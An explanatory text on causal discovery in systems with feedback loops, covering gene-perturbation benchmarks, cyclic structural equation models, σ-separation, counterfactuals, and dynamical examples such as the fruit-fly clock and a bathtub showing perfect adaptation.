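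Biologists can now carry out far more interventions than Sachs and colleagues could. With a technique called CRISPR interference, they can reduce the activity of one chosen gene in each cell and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in the same cell. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, turned two such screens into a test for methods that infer causal graphs:

| Cell line | Cells | Undisturbed cells | Genes targeted |
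|---|---|---|---|
| K562 (leukaemia) | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
| RPE1 (epithelial) | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so CausalBench scores the methods indirectly. It compares their predicted arrows with databases of known interactions and tests them on a fifth of the cells, which it withholds from the methods. For each predicted arrow from one gene to another, it measures how much the second gene's activity changes when the first is suppressed. For pairs with no predicted path between them, it counts how often there is still a significant change.

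Methods that use the interventions did no better than methods that use only undisturbed cells, although in theory they should. GIES, for example, did no better than GES, the observational method it extends. The top-ranked methods were GRNBoost on K562 and Sortnregress on RPE1, and neither uses interventions or comes from causal theory. One reason is that most of the causal methods could not handle so many genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and analysed each group separately. A gene in one group could then be an unmeasured common cause of two genes in another. Gene networks also contain feedback loops, which most of the methods cannot represent.

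The organisers then held a public contest. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues report in *The CausalBench challenge* that the winning methods clearly improved on the earlier ones. Mean Difference, one of the best methods and also one of the simplest, ranks the link between two genes by how much the average activity of one changes when the other is suppressed. This estimates the total effect, and CausalBench's main score also rewards large total effects. If A affected C only through B, a false arrow from A to C could still score well. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method finds strong effects, but not that it finds direct ones.

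In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested six methods on simulated and real cells. In simulations with 10 genes and no measurement noise, two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means a perfect graph. Mean Difference scored 0.80, partly because it mistook indirect effects for direct ones. With 40 genes and realistic noise, however, Mean Difference was the most accurate. DCDI could not finish within 48 hours when there were more than 50 genes.

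The real data came from melanoma cells, with an average of 160 cells for each suppressed gene. Mean Difference again scored highest, and several causal methods did little better than chance. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 genes, no two methods agreed on more than 4.8% of the links that either found, so at most one of the methods' graphs can be close to the truth.

Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, applied a method called inspre to 788 genes in K562 cells. It starts from the measured effects of the interventions and searches for an approximate inverse with few arrows, much like the calculation that recovered the −4. Two other methods, both tested on 218,331 melanoma cells, assume less about what the experimenter knows. The method in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured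 Confounders* (2025) allows for unmeasured common causes, and *SCOUT* (2026) works even when it is not known which genes the interventions targeted. Both predicted the effects of unseen interventions better than the methods they were compared with. Predicting unseen interventions is a harder test than fitting the original data, although a model can predict a total effect correctly while getting the route wrong.

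Independent evidence about direct links is still scarce. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) checks its results for 200 genes against 504 links from experiments that show where proteins bind to DNA. But a protein can bind near a gene without changing the gene's activity, and the binding data are incomplete, so when the two sources disagree, either could be wrong.

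Some researchers hope to fill the gaps with simulated experiments. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, a neural network predicted the results of interventions that nobody had carried out. Adding these predictions to the real data reduced the number of links that the best CausalBench methods missed. However, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang gave the predictions of four such models to four inference algorithms and found that the models exaggerated the effects of interventions, which made the inferred networks worse.

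## Feedback loops

In many systems, the effects of a variable eventually come back to it. The price of a product affects how much of it firms supply, and the quantity they supply affects the price. Genes and hormones regulate one another in the same way. The method of solving equations in causal order doesn't work for such a system, because the variables in a loop have no causal order. Adding one arrow to the A, B, C system, from C back to B, is enough to show what changes:

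```
A = U_A
B = 2A − 0.2C + U_B
C = 3B − 4A + U_C
```

These equations describe the values at which the system settles once influences have had time to go round the loop. Since B and C depend on each other, one has to solve their equations together. Substituting C's equation into B's gives:

```
B    = 2A − 0.2 × (3B − 4A + U_C) + U_B
1.6B = 2.8A + U_B − 0.2U_C
```

Dividing by 1.6, and then putting the result into C's equation, gives the solution:

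```
B = 1.75A + 0.625U_B − 0.125U_C
C = 1.25A + 1.875U_B + 0.625U_C
```

Without the loop, raising A by 1 raises both B and C by 2. With the loop, it raises B by 1.75 and C by 1.25.

The 1.6 comes from the loop gain, which is the product of the direct effects around the loop. Here it is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. Suppose something pushes B up by 1. C then rises by 3, which lowers B by 0.6, which lowers C by 1.8, which raises B by 0.36, and so on. The changes in B add up to:

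```
1 − 0.6 + 0.36 − 0.216 + ... = 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625
```

A single loop multiplies the effect of a push by 1 / (1 − loop gain). A negative loop gain weakens the effect, while a gain between 0 and 1 strengthens it. We can still multiply the coefficients along each route and add the results, but because every route here touches the loop, we must then divide the total by 1 − loop gain. The two routes from A to C contribute 6 and −4, which add up to 2, and the loop gain is −0.6, so the effect of A on C is 2 / 1.6 = 1.25.

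### Holding a variable and pushing it

Take the same case as before, with U_A at 1 and the other two noise terms at 0.5. Each intervention below either fixes a variable one unit above its undisturbed value or adds 1 to its equation:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| do(A = 2) | 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| do(B = 3) | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B pushed by 1 | 1 | 2.625 | 4.375 |
| do(C = 3.5) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
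| C pushed by 1 | 1 | 1.875 | 3.125 |

A hard intervention that holds B at 3 removes the arrow from C to B. This cuts the loop, so C rises by 3. A shift intervention pushes B but leaves its equation in force, so the rise in C pulls B back down. B ends up only 0.625 higher, and C rises by 1.875.

Without the loop, both interventions on B would have raised C by 3. Because of the loop, the predicted effect depends on whether the tool holds the variable at a set value or only pushes it. Suppose an experimenter gives a fixed dose that adds 1 to B, and describes this as setting B one unit higher. The experimenter expects C to rise by 3, sees it rise by 1.875, and may wrongly conclude that the 3 in C's equation is too large. Measuring B would prevent this mistake by showing that B rose by only 0.625, so C still rose by 3 for each unit of B (1.875 / 0.625).

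A doctor who will give every patient the same dose needs the 1.875, while one who will adjust the dose until B is one unit higher needs the 3 and will have to push B by 1.6 to get there.

### A loop gain of 1

Now replace the −0.2 with 1/3, so that C raises B instead of lowering it. The loop gain is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Substituting C's equation into B's gives:

```
B = 2A + (3B − 4A + U_C) / 3 + U_B
0 = (2/3)A + U_B + U_C / 3
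```

B cancels out. In the usual case the right-hand side is about 1.33, so no values of B and C satisfy both equations. If A and the noise terms made it exactly 0, any value of B would work. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter pair of examples. The equations X = Y and Y = X have infinitely many solutions, while X = Y + 1 and Y = X have none.

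Holding B at 3 would restore the solution, because it cuts the loop and leaves C = 5.5. An intervention can therefore have a definite result even in a model that has no solution without it.

A loop gain close to 1 is also a problem, because a small error in a coefficient then has a large effect on the prediction. If C's effect on B is 0.3, the loop gain is 0.9, and pushing B up by 1 raises B by 10 and C by 30. If C's effect on B is 0.5, the gain is 1.5 and the formula gives a multiplier of −2, so pushing B up by 1 should lower it by 2. This is the correct solution of the equations, but whether a real system would settle there depends on how it changes over time.

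### Several solutions: the genetic toggle switch

Nonlinear loops can have a few separate solutions. In 2000, Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built one in the bacterium *E. coli* from two genes, each of which makes a protein that switches the other gene off. Whichever gene is active keeps the other inactive. A temporary chemical or heat treatment could flip the cells from one state to the other, and they stayed there after the treatment ended.

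A simplified version, with invented numbers, has two equations for the amounts of the two proteins:

```
X = 2.5 / (1 + Y²)
Y = 2.5 / (1 + X²)
```

There are three solutions. In one, X is 2 and Y is 0.5, and in another these values are reversed. In the third, both are about 1.1, but a real cell would not stay there, because the slightest disturbance would grow.

Suppose an experimenter temporarily adds 0.5 to the equation for X:

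| Before | During the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| X = 2, Y = 0.5 | X = 2.8, Y = 0.3 | X = 2, Y = 0.5 |
| X = 0.5, Y = 2 | X = 2.8, Y = 0.3 | X = 2, Y = 0.5 |

The push has no lasting effect in the first cell, but it flips the switch in the second, where X stays 1.5 higher. A push smaller than about 0.05 would leave the second cell in its old state. An experimenter who averaged over a population with half its cells in each state would find a lasting rise of 0.75, even though X does not rise by that amount in any individual cell.

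Predicting what a push on X does therefore requires knowing which state the cell is in, as well as the equations. The effect of holding X at a fixed value is easier to predict, because this cuts the loop and leaves one possible value of Y. Once the experimenter releases X, the cell has two stable states again, and which one it settles into depends on the value at which X was held.

### Which properties of loop-free models survive

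Bongers and colleagues worked out which familiar properties can fail in models with loops and gave conditions that restore them. Most of the conditions require some group of equations to have exactly one solution. (They allow exceptions for noise values that have zero probability.)

| Property of loop-free models | What can go wrong with loops | A condition that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The equations have one solution | There may be none, or several | The full set of equations has exactly one solution for given noise terms |
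| Every hard intervention leaves one solution | An intervention can remove the solution or create several | The equations of the remaining variables have exactly one solution, whatever the held values |
| One can leave variables out of the model | No smaller model gives the same results | The equations of the omitted variables have exactly one solution, given the rest |
| Setting a variable changes only its descendants | Other variables can change too | After the intervention, the equations for the affected variable and its other ancestors have exactly one solution |

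An example based on one of theirs shows how an intervention can remove a solution:

```
X = Y + Z + U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = −Y + U_Z
```

The loop between X and Y has a gain of 1, and the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X has a gain of −1. The two loops cancel, so X equals U_X + U_Z. Fixing Z breaks the second loop and leaves only the first, and because its gain is 1, the equations no longer have a solution in general. Observing only the undisturbed system would give no warning of this.

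The last row of the table shows a stranger result, from another of their examples. Setting X1 to 5 makes X4 equal to 5, even though the only arrow out of X1 goes to X2 and no path leads from X2 to X4. The equation for X3 is X3 = X3, which allows any value, and X4 copies X3. But the equation for X2 can be satisfied only when X3 equals X1, so X3 and X4 must both equal X1. The example is artificial, but it shows that a modeller cannot simply assume that the arrows in a cyclic graph have their usual meaning.

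To avoid checking each condition separately, Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models. A model is simple if every group of its equations has exactly one solution for that group's variables, given the noise terms and any values of the other variables. All loop-free models are simple. In a simple model, every hard intervention and counterfactual has a single answer, any variables can be left out, and the arrows have their usual causal meaning.

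The A, B, C system with the −0.2 is simple, because B's equation, C's equation and the two together each have a unique solution. A linear model with a single loop is simple whenever the loop gain is not 1. The X, Y, Z system is not simple, because the equations for X and Y have no unique solution when Z is held fixed. The toggle switch is not simple either, so the class excludes systems that biologists build for their two stable states.

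### Testing for independence with σ-separation

In a graph without loops, a standard test called d-separation shows which variables must be independent once we know the values of certain others. It checks every path between two variables. A known variable in the middle of a path blocks it, unless two of the path's arrows point to that variable. A variable that two of the path's arrows point to blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the known values.

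This test can fail in a loop. Bongers and colleagues use an example that goes back to work by Peter Spirtes:

```
X1 = U1
X2 = U2
X3 = X1 × X4 + U3
X4 = X2 × X3 + U4
```

X3 and X4 form a loop, with X1 acting on one and X2 on the other. X1 and X2 are dependent once X3 and X4 are known, although d-separation implies that they are independent.

This happens because the loop gain, X1 × X2, varies from case to case. If X3 and X4 are known, then U3 must be X3 − X1 × X4, and U4 must be X4 − X2 × X3. The first expression contains only X1 and the second only X2, so these requirements alone would not connect X1 and X2. But solving the loop multiplies the probability by the absolute value of 1 − X1 × X2, which contains both. Among cases in which X3 and X4 are close to 0, for example, X1 and X2 are hardly ever both close to 1. It is much more common for X1 to be close to 1 and X2 close to −1.

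Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij developed a replacement called σ-separation, which changes only the rule for known variables in the middle of a path. Such a variable now blocks the path only if one of its arrows along the path points outside its own loop. Overlapping loops count as one. In the example, the arrow from X3 to X4 stays inside the loop, so knowing X3 doesn't block the path, and σ-separation does not predict that X1 and X2 are independent.

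The new test is valid if each loop's equations have exactly one solution, given what enters the loop from outside. It predicts fewer independences than the old test, so a researcher can rule out fewer graphs with it. The old test remains valid for linear models in which every variable has its own continuously varying noise term. In those models the loop gain is constant, so the extra factor is too. The old test also holds for some models with discrete variables.

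Many methods for loop-free graphs work for simple models once σ-separation replaces d-separation. Methods that learn graphs from independences must also assume a matching version of faithfulness. Bongers and colleagues knew of no proof that this assumption usually holds in simple models with loops.

### Recovering the links from pushes

The matrix inversion that recovered the coefficients of the loop-free system also works with the loop. The experimenter pushes each variable separately and records how much every variable responds to a push of one unit:

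```
Responses                        Inverse
      Push A  Push B  Push C           A     B     C
A     1       0       0          A     1     0     0
B     1.75    0.625   −0.125     B    −2     1     0.2
C     1.25    1.875   0.625      C     4    −3     1
```

Reversing the signs of the off-diagonal entries of the inverse gives the direct effects of 2, −0.2, −4 and 3. This works because the solution of any linear model, as Ni writes it, is the noise terms multiplied by the inverse of a matrix. That matrix has ones on its diagonal and the sign-reversed direct effects everywhere else. A push has the same effect as a change in a noise term, so the matrix of responses is this inverse, and inverting it recovers the original matrix.

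The calculation can also be done by hand. Pushing A or B doesn't change C's equation, so in both experiments the change in C must come from the changes in A and B. When B is pushed, C changes by 1.875 and B by 0.625, so the effect of B on C is 3. When A is pushed, B changes by 1.75, which contributes 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 to the change in C. The total change in C is only 1.25, so the direct effect of A on C must be −4. Finding C's equation requires pushing the other variables, but not C.

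Biologists call this approach modular response analysis, which Boris Kholodenko and colleagues published in 2002 for signalling and gene networks. Real networks are not linear, so the pushes have to be small enough for a linear approximation to be good. The experimenter doesn't need to know how strong each push was. If the push on B were twice as strong as intended, its column of responses would double and the B row of the inverse would halve to −1, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing the row by its diagonal entry, 0.5, restores the correct numbers. The same division makes the method work for hard interventions.

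Each push does have to act on only one variable. Suppose the tool for B also adds 0.5 directly to C. In the system without a loop, this side effect raised the estimated effect of B on C from 3 to 3.5. With the loop, the estimate becomes 3.9, because C changes by 2.19 while B rises by only 0.56. The same side effect causes a larger error because the loop makes B's response smaller.

For every pair of variables, the linear method of Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines needs one experiment that randomises the first and leaves the second free, and another that does the reverse. Antti Hyttinen, Frederick Eberhardt and Patrik Hoyer proved in 2012 that this condition is sufficient for linear models with loops and unmeasured common causes, and that it is also necessary without further assumptions. The equations must also have a unique solution in every experiment.

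The A, B, C system shows why the condition is necessary. If an experimenter randomises A and B but never C, the following equations predict the same average effects as the true ones:

```
B = 1.75A + U_B
C = 3B − 4A + U_C
```

The experimenter cannot use the remaining correlation between B and C to rule out graphs without a loop, because an unmeasured common cause could also produce that correlation. Randomising C does rule them out, because B then falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in C.

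*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that combines several datasets, which may cover different variables and include both observations and experiments. The method translates the independences in the data into logical statements and uses a general-purpose solver to check which graphs are consistent with them. It then classifies each possible arrow as present, absent or undetermined by the data. It allows loops and unmeasured common causes, but it relies on d-separation, so its results may be wrong for nonlinear loops like the one between X3 and X4.

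### Errors from ignoring a loop

Someone who doesn't suspect a loop may fit a loop-free model to undisturbed data. If all the noise terms in the A, B, C system are independent and normal with a variance of 1, a regression of C on A and B gives coefficients of −3.46 and 2.69 instead of −4 and 3. The same regression gave the correct values without the loop, but the loop lets U_C affect B, so a high B is partly a sign of a low U_C.

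The fitted model matches the undisturbed data perfectly, but only some of its predictions about interventions are right:

| | Actual effect | Prediction without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| C, when A rises by 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| C, when B is held 1 higher | 3 | 2.69 |
| C, when B is pushed by 1 | 1.875 | 2.69 |
| B, when C is held 1 higher | −0.2 | 0 |

Testing the model by changing A would only give the modeller false confidence in it. In the preprint *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) warn about the kind of error in the last row. They study computer models of particular real systems, called digital twins, and point out that removing a feedback arrow can remove the path that carries an intervention's effect.

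They also give an example in which two different loops between variables V1 and V2 produce the same data, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Setting V2 one unit higher raises V1 by 0.2 in the first system and by 0.4 in the second. (The effects of V1 on V2 are 1/3 and 1/8, respectively.) A regression of V1 on V2 gives a slope of 0.5 for both systems, which overstates the effect of V2 on V1 in each.

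Loops also make a common test for unmeasured common causes unreliable. In a loop-free model, if observing B and setting B lead to different predictions for C, and C does not cause B, then something else must affect both B and C. In the A, B, C system, the regression with A held constant gives 2.69 and an experiment gives 3, even though the noise terms are independent. Bongers and colleagues knew of no simple test for a common cause of two variables in the same loop.

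### Counterfactuals in systems with loops

The three steps for counterfactuals still work if the equations have a unique solution. Suppose we observe A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2.5. The equations give 0.5 for both U_B and U_C. If someone had held B at 1, C would have been 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5. If someone had instead subtracted 1 from the equation for B, B would have settled at 1.375 and C at 0.625. Anyone asking what would have happened "if B had been lower" therefore needs to specify how B was lowered.

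*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025, preprint) gives a condition under which such questions have exactly one answer. When any two sets of values for the variables are put into the right-hand sides of the equations, with the same noise terms, the results must be closer together than the original values by at least some fixed proportion. Saha and colleagues prove that a model with this property is simple, and that it remains simple after an intervention that adds any amount to the right-hand side of an equation or multiplies that side by a number between −1 and 1.

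The multiplier is limited to keep the loop gain from reaching 1, which would leave the model without a solution. If C's effect on B were 1/6, the loop gain would be 0.5, and doubling the right-hand side of B's equation would raise it to 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be simple. The A, B, C system as written does not meet it, because a difference of 1 in B becomes a difference of 3 in C. The system does meet it if we measure C in units four times as large and A in units a hundredth of the size, because the largest difference then always shrinks by at least 18%. If a model fails the condition, it is therefore worth trying other units before concluding that the model is not simple.

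Dadgostari and Nazemi consider how to check a model's counterfactuals against experiments. They allow equations with several solutions if a fixed rule selects one and interventions don't change that rule. A model of the toggle switch would need such a rule before anyone could use it to say what a particular cell would have done. They also require each variable to rise steadily with its own noise term, so that an observed value shows whether the noise was high or low. Inferring the noise this way requires knowing how the variable responds when someone sets its causes. Observational data are not enough, because in a loop a variable's noise also affects its causes.

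A model can agree well with experiments and still be wrong. Dadgostari and Nazemi show how to construct, under certain conditions, two systems that give the same results in every experiment on a finite list but have different counterfactuals. They also warn against comparing only averages and variances. A normal noise term and a skewed one can both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, yet the normal one exceeds 2 in 2.3% of cases and the skewed one in 5.0%. A model that assumes normal noise when the noise is actually skewed could predict every average correctly and still underestimate by about half how often the variable reaches a dangerous level.

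## Mechanisms that oscillate or settle into equilibrium

The equations for the loop between B and C give the values at which the system settles, but not how it gets there. Some systems never settle. In a fruit fly's body clock, for example, a protein's level rises and falls about once a day. Other systems settle in a way that undoes the effect of an intervention, so an experimenter who looks only at the final state sees no response.

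A causal model can represent time by giving each quantity a separate variable for each moment, such as the temperature at noon and the temperature at one o'clock. It can also model only the resting values, as the equations for B and C did, or treat a quantity's whole course over time, its trajectory, as the value of a single variable. The choice affects what it means to fix a variable.

### Unrolling a loop into time steps

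Take the A, B, C system with the −0.2 arrow from C back to B, and suppose that B and C each respond one step later:

```
B(next) = 2A − 0.2 × C(now) + U_B
C(next) = 3 × B(now) − 4A + U_C
```

The graph of this model has no loop, because every arrow between B and C runs from an earlier moment to a later one. In the usual case, B starts at 2 and C at 2.5. If someone permanently adds 1 to the equation for B, the values change as follows:

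| Step | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.62 | 4.36 |

They approach 2.625 and 4.375, the values the resting equations gave for the same push. But this doesn't always happen. If the effect of C on B is −0.4, the loop gain is −1.2. The resting equations still have exactly one solution, but each trip round the loop now multiplies a deviation by −1.2, so the swings keep growing. If B and C instead moved gradually towards the values their equations give, the system would settle. The resting equations are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether the system will ever reach the values they predict.

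Gebharter and Kaiser (2014), in *Causal Graphs and Biological Mechanisms*, unroll a biological loop in this way. Canola plants make fatty acids from a substance called acetyl-CoA, with the help of an enzyme. When the product accumulates, it binds to the enzyme and inactivates it, so the plant doesn't waste resources by making too much. The model has four concentrations and five arrows:

```
Acetyl-CoA     → Product          raises it
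Active enzyme  → Product          raises it
Product        → Bound enzyme     raises it
Bound enzyme   → Active enzyme    lowers it
Active enzyme  → Acetyl-CoA       lowers it
```

In this form, the product is both a cause and an effect of the bound enzyme. The correlation between them reflects both directions of influence, so it doesn't measure the strength of either. The unrolled graph has a copy of each of the four variables at every stage, and each arrow leads from one stage to the next. One can then predict the probable amount of product at stage 5 from the concentrations at stage 1 and an intervention on the acetyl-CoA at stage 3.

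Each variable also has a dashed arrow to its own next value. Gebharter and Kaiser leave open whether these arrows are causal, because a later concentration may depend on an earlier one by definition.

If the time steps are too short, an influence may not have time to reach its effect, and the correlation between the two disappears. Steps that are too long make the model skip over intermediate causes. For example, acetyl-CoA affects the bound enzyme only through the product, but if each step covers two stages, knowing the product no longer removes the correlation between acetyl-CoA and the bound enzyme. A method that learns graphs from data could then draw an arrow between them for a direct effect that doesn't exist.

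### Goldbeter's fruit-fly clock

The fruit fly's clock depends on a gene called *per*. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (M) and uses the RNA to make a protein, PER. Chemical changes turn the new protein (P0) into a second form (P1) and then a third (P2), which can enter the cell nucleus. The protein in the nucleus (PN) slows the copying of *per*. Less RNA then leads to less protein, and when the protein level has fallen far enough, copying speeds up again.

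In 1995 Albert Goldbeter wrote a differential equation for each of the five concentrations. The equations for the RNA and the nuclear protein are:

```
dM/dt  = v × K⁴ / (K⁴ + PN⁴) − breakdown of M
dPN/dt = k1 × P2 − k2 × PN
```

Here dM/dt is the rate at which M changes, and v, K, k1 and k2 are constants. Goldbeter used a computer to show that the concentrations oscillate steadily for some values of the constants. The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen have stressed that the list of steps alone cannot explain the oscillation, because the same steps with other constants may not produce a stable rhythm.

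Weber (2016), in *On the Incompatibility of Dynamical Biological Mechanisms and Causal Graphs*, first shows that one can turn Goldbeter's model into structural equations by using time steps. The equation for PN becomes:

```
PN(next) = PN(now) + (k1 × P2(now) − k2 × PN(now)) × step
```

For example, if k1 is 2, k2 is 1, P2 is 0.5, PN is 0.6 and each step is 0.1 hours, the next value of PN is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Weber accepts that this version represents both the causes and their timing, but he objects that it is only an approximation, that it omits the rates of change, and that it derives from the differential equations, which connect the clock to the general theory of enzymes.

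He then argues that the differential equations themselves are not a structural causal model, because they are not modular in variables. To show how the production of RNA depends on PN, an experimenter would have to hold PN at some value. Its rate of change would then be zero, so the equation for dPN/dt would no longer apply. Holding PN fixed would also stop the clock's oscillation, which the model has to explain.

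The alternative is to add some protein at one moment and then let the system evolve according to the equations, which Weber calls a "push and let go" intervention. This may leave all the equations intact, but they have no exact solution that can be written as a formula. Predicting the result therefore requires a step-by-step calculation, which Weber counts as using the time-step model instead.

He concludes that defenders of causal models face a dilemma. If the differential equations have no causal content, causal models leave out something that helps to explain the clock. If they do, causal models fail to represent some of it.

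The argument about holding PN fixed is weak, because a hard intervention on PN replaces PN's own equation by definition. The equations for M, P0, P1 and P2 keep their form and parameters, which is all that modularity requires. Those four concentrations keep changing until they settle, so the model predicts the rhythm will stop. Experiments can test this kind of prediction. In 1971, Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found mutant flies with no daily rhythm and mapped the fault to the gene now called *per*.

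The lack of a formula is not a strong objection either. Under mild conditions, differential equations with given starting values have exactly one solution, and a computer can approximate it as closely as anyone needs. The time steps are then a way to calculate what the equations imply.

Weber's criticism does apply to models of the resting state. He discusses a method by Joris Mooij, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf (2013) that sets the rates of change to zero to describe where the system comes to rest. An undisturbed clock never comes to rest, so this method cannot describe its rhythm. He is also right that nobody can set PN independently of its rate of change. A graph with separate nodes for the two would break the rule against variables that overlap in meaning.

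### Trajectories as variables

Treating trajectories as variables avoids these problems. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, suggest rewriting differential equations as integrals. For the nuclear protein, this gives:

```
PN(t) = PN(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (k1 × P2(s) − k2 × PN(s)) ds
```

The integral adds up all the changes since the start. For any starting value and any trajectory of P2, only one trajectory of PN satisfies the equation. The equation therefore gives PN as a function of its direct cause, as a structural equation should. The rate of change is no longer a separate variable, and the starting value is now an explicit input.

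An intervention replaces this equation with a trajectory the experimenter chooses. A constant trajectory stops the clock. The experimenter could also make PN rise and fall every 20 hours. The model would then predict that the RNA eventually follows a 20-hour rhythm. A model of the resting state cannot represent this experiment.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues developed such models in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2018) to describe a system's long-run behaviour under interventions that may vary over time. The models require the system to end up on the same trajectory wherever it starts. This excludes a free-running clock, because two identical clocks that start six hours apart stay six hours apart. Stephan Bongers, Tineke Blom and Mooij instead study solutions for given starting values in *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2022) and also allow for random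 influences, so their framework can include a free-running clock.

The clock therefore fits into a structural causal model, which answers most of Weber's dilemma. However, a statement such as "PN affects M" now relates two whole curves, so it no longer has a single coefficient. Adding the same amount of protein could set the clock forwards or backwards, depending on the time of day.

### Perfect adaptation in a bathtub

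When a system settles, people often measure only its resting state. A bathtub example from Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon (1994) shows what such measurements can miss. Water flows in at 10 litres a minute and flows out at a rate equal to the drain size times the water depth. With a drain of size 2, the water settles at a depth of 5, because 2 × 5 = 10.

Now someone halves the drain to 1. The outflow immediately drops to 5 and the water starts to rise. As it gets deeper, it flows out faster. If each litre raises the depth by 1, the values are:

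| | Depth | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 10 |
| Just after | 5 | 5 |
| 1 minute later | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 2 minutes later | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| After settling | 10 | 10 |

Someone who measured the outflow straight away would conclude that halving the drain halves the outflow, while someone who measured it an hour later would conclude that the drain has no effect on it. Both measurements are correct for the times at which they were taken.

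The outflow shows perfect adaptation because it responds at first to a lasting change and then returns exactly to its old value. The depth does not adapt, and its permanent rise brings the outflow back. Living things use similar means to keep their temperature and blood sugar roughly constant, a process biologists call homeostasis.

In the A, B, C system with a direct effect of −6, two routes cancelled because their coefficients happened to match. In the bathtub, cancellation does not depend on matching coefficients. The depth keeps changing until the outflow equals the inflow, so the final outflow is 10 for any open drain. Across bathtubs with different taps and drains, drain size and final outflow would be unrelated, although the drain acts directly on the outflow. A modeller therefore cannot defend faithfulness here by arguing that exact cancellation is unlikely.

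Blom and Mooij find the same behaviour in a model of a viral infection. It has equations for healthy cells, infected cells and the immune response. With the values from their simulation, the immune response changes at this rate:

```
Rate of change = (0.1 × infected cells − 0.25) × immune response
```

The immune response grows when there are more than 2.5 infected cells (in the model's units) and shrinks when there are fewer, so it can stay constant only when there are exactly 2.5. If the body starts producing healthy cells at a rate of 2.0 instead of 1.6, the virus has more cells to infect. The immune response eventually rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and the number of infected cells returns to 2.5.

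The number of infected cells also returns to 2.5 if a drug makes them die faster. Raising their death rate from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the immune response from 0.10 to 0.04, which offsets the drug exactly. A trial that counted infected cells only after the infection had stabilised would show no effect on their number, even though the drug kills them. In this model, lowering the number permanently would require changing how the immune response grows or dies away.

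### Simon's causal ordering algorithm

In 1953 Simon published a procedure, now called the causal ordering algorithm, for working out which variables depend on which in a set of equations. The modeller does not have to say in advance which equation belongs to which variable. For the bathtub at rest, the equations are:

```
1. Inflow = 10
2. Drain = 2
3. Inflow − Outflow = 0
4. Outflow = Drain × Depth
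```

The third equation comes from the rate of change of the depth, which is zero when the water level is steady. At each stage, the algorithm looks for the smallest group of equations that contains as many unknown variables as equations. That group determines those variables. The algorithm then treats them as known, draws arrows to them from any other variables in the same equations, and repeats the search:

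1. Equation 1 contains only the inflow, and equation 2 contains only the drain. Each determines its variable alone.
2. With the inflow known, equation 3 has one unknown, the outflow. An arrow runs from inflow to outflow.
3. With the outflow and the drain known, equation 4 has one unknown, the depth. Arrows run to the depth from the outflow and from the drain.

If two equations had the same two unknowns, like those for B and C in the loop, the algorithm would put them in one group and solve them together.

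The result looks odd, because equation 3 came from the depth but determines the outflow, while equation 4 describes how water flows out but determines the depth. Yet it correctly shows that the drain affects the final depth but not the final outflow. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, prove the general rule. Changing an equation can affect only the variables that its group determines and the variables that can be reached from them along the arrows, provided that each group has exactly one solution before and after the change. In the bathtub:

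| Change | Equation changed | Final outflow | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 5 |
| Tap opened to 12 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Drain halved | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Rain adds 2 litres a minute | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Grate blocks half the flow through the drain | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Blom and colleagues' model of a bathtub has a separate variable for water pressure. They imagine moving the bathtub to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. The water would settle about six times as deep, while the pressure and the outflow would be the same as on Earth.

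Blom and Mooij use causal ordering to find perfect adaptation without running a simulation. They draw one graph from the differential equations and another from the equilibrium equations. If a path leads from an input to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly to that input. This assumes that the system settles into equilibrium and that the input affects the variable at least temporarily.

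The test can miss adaptation. In a model of a basic enzyme reaction, it detects adaptation only after the modeller adds two of the resting equations together, which removes a term they share. A modeller who finds no adaptation should therefore try rewriting the equations before ruling it out.

### Settling before or after the intervention

The arrows from causal ordering are easy to misuse. Someone might treat the resting equations as ordinary structural equations, each with the variable it determines on the left:

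```
Outflow = Inflow
Depth   = Outflow / Drain
```

In this model, do(Depth = 8) replaces the second equation and leaves the outflow at 10. But if someone actually keeps the water at a depth of 8 by pouring in more from a bucket, the outflow is 2 × 8 = 16, because the drain has size 2.

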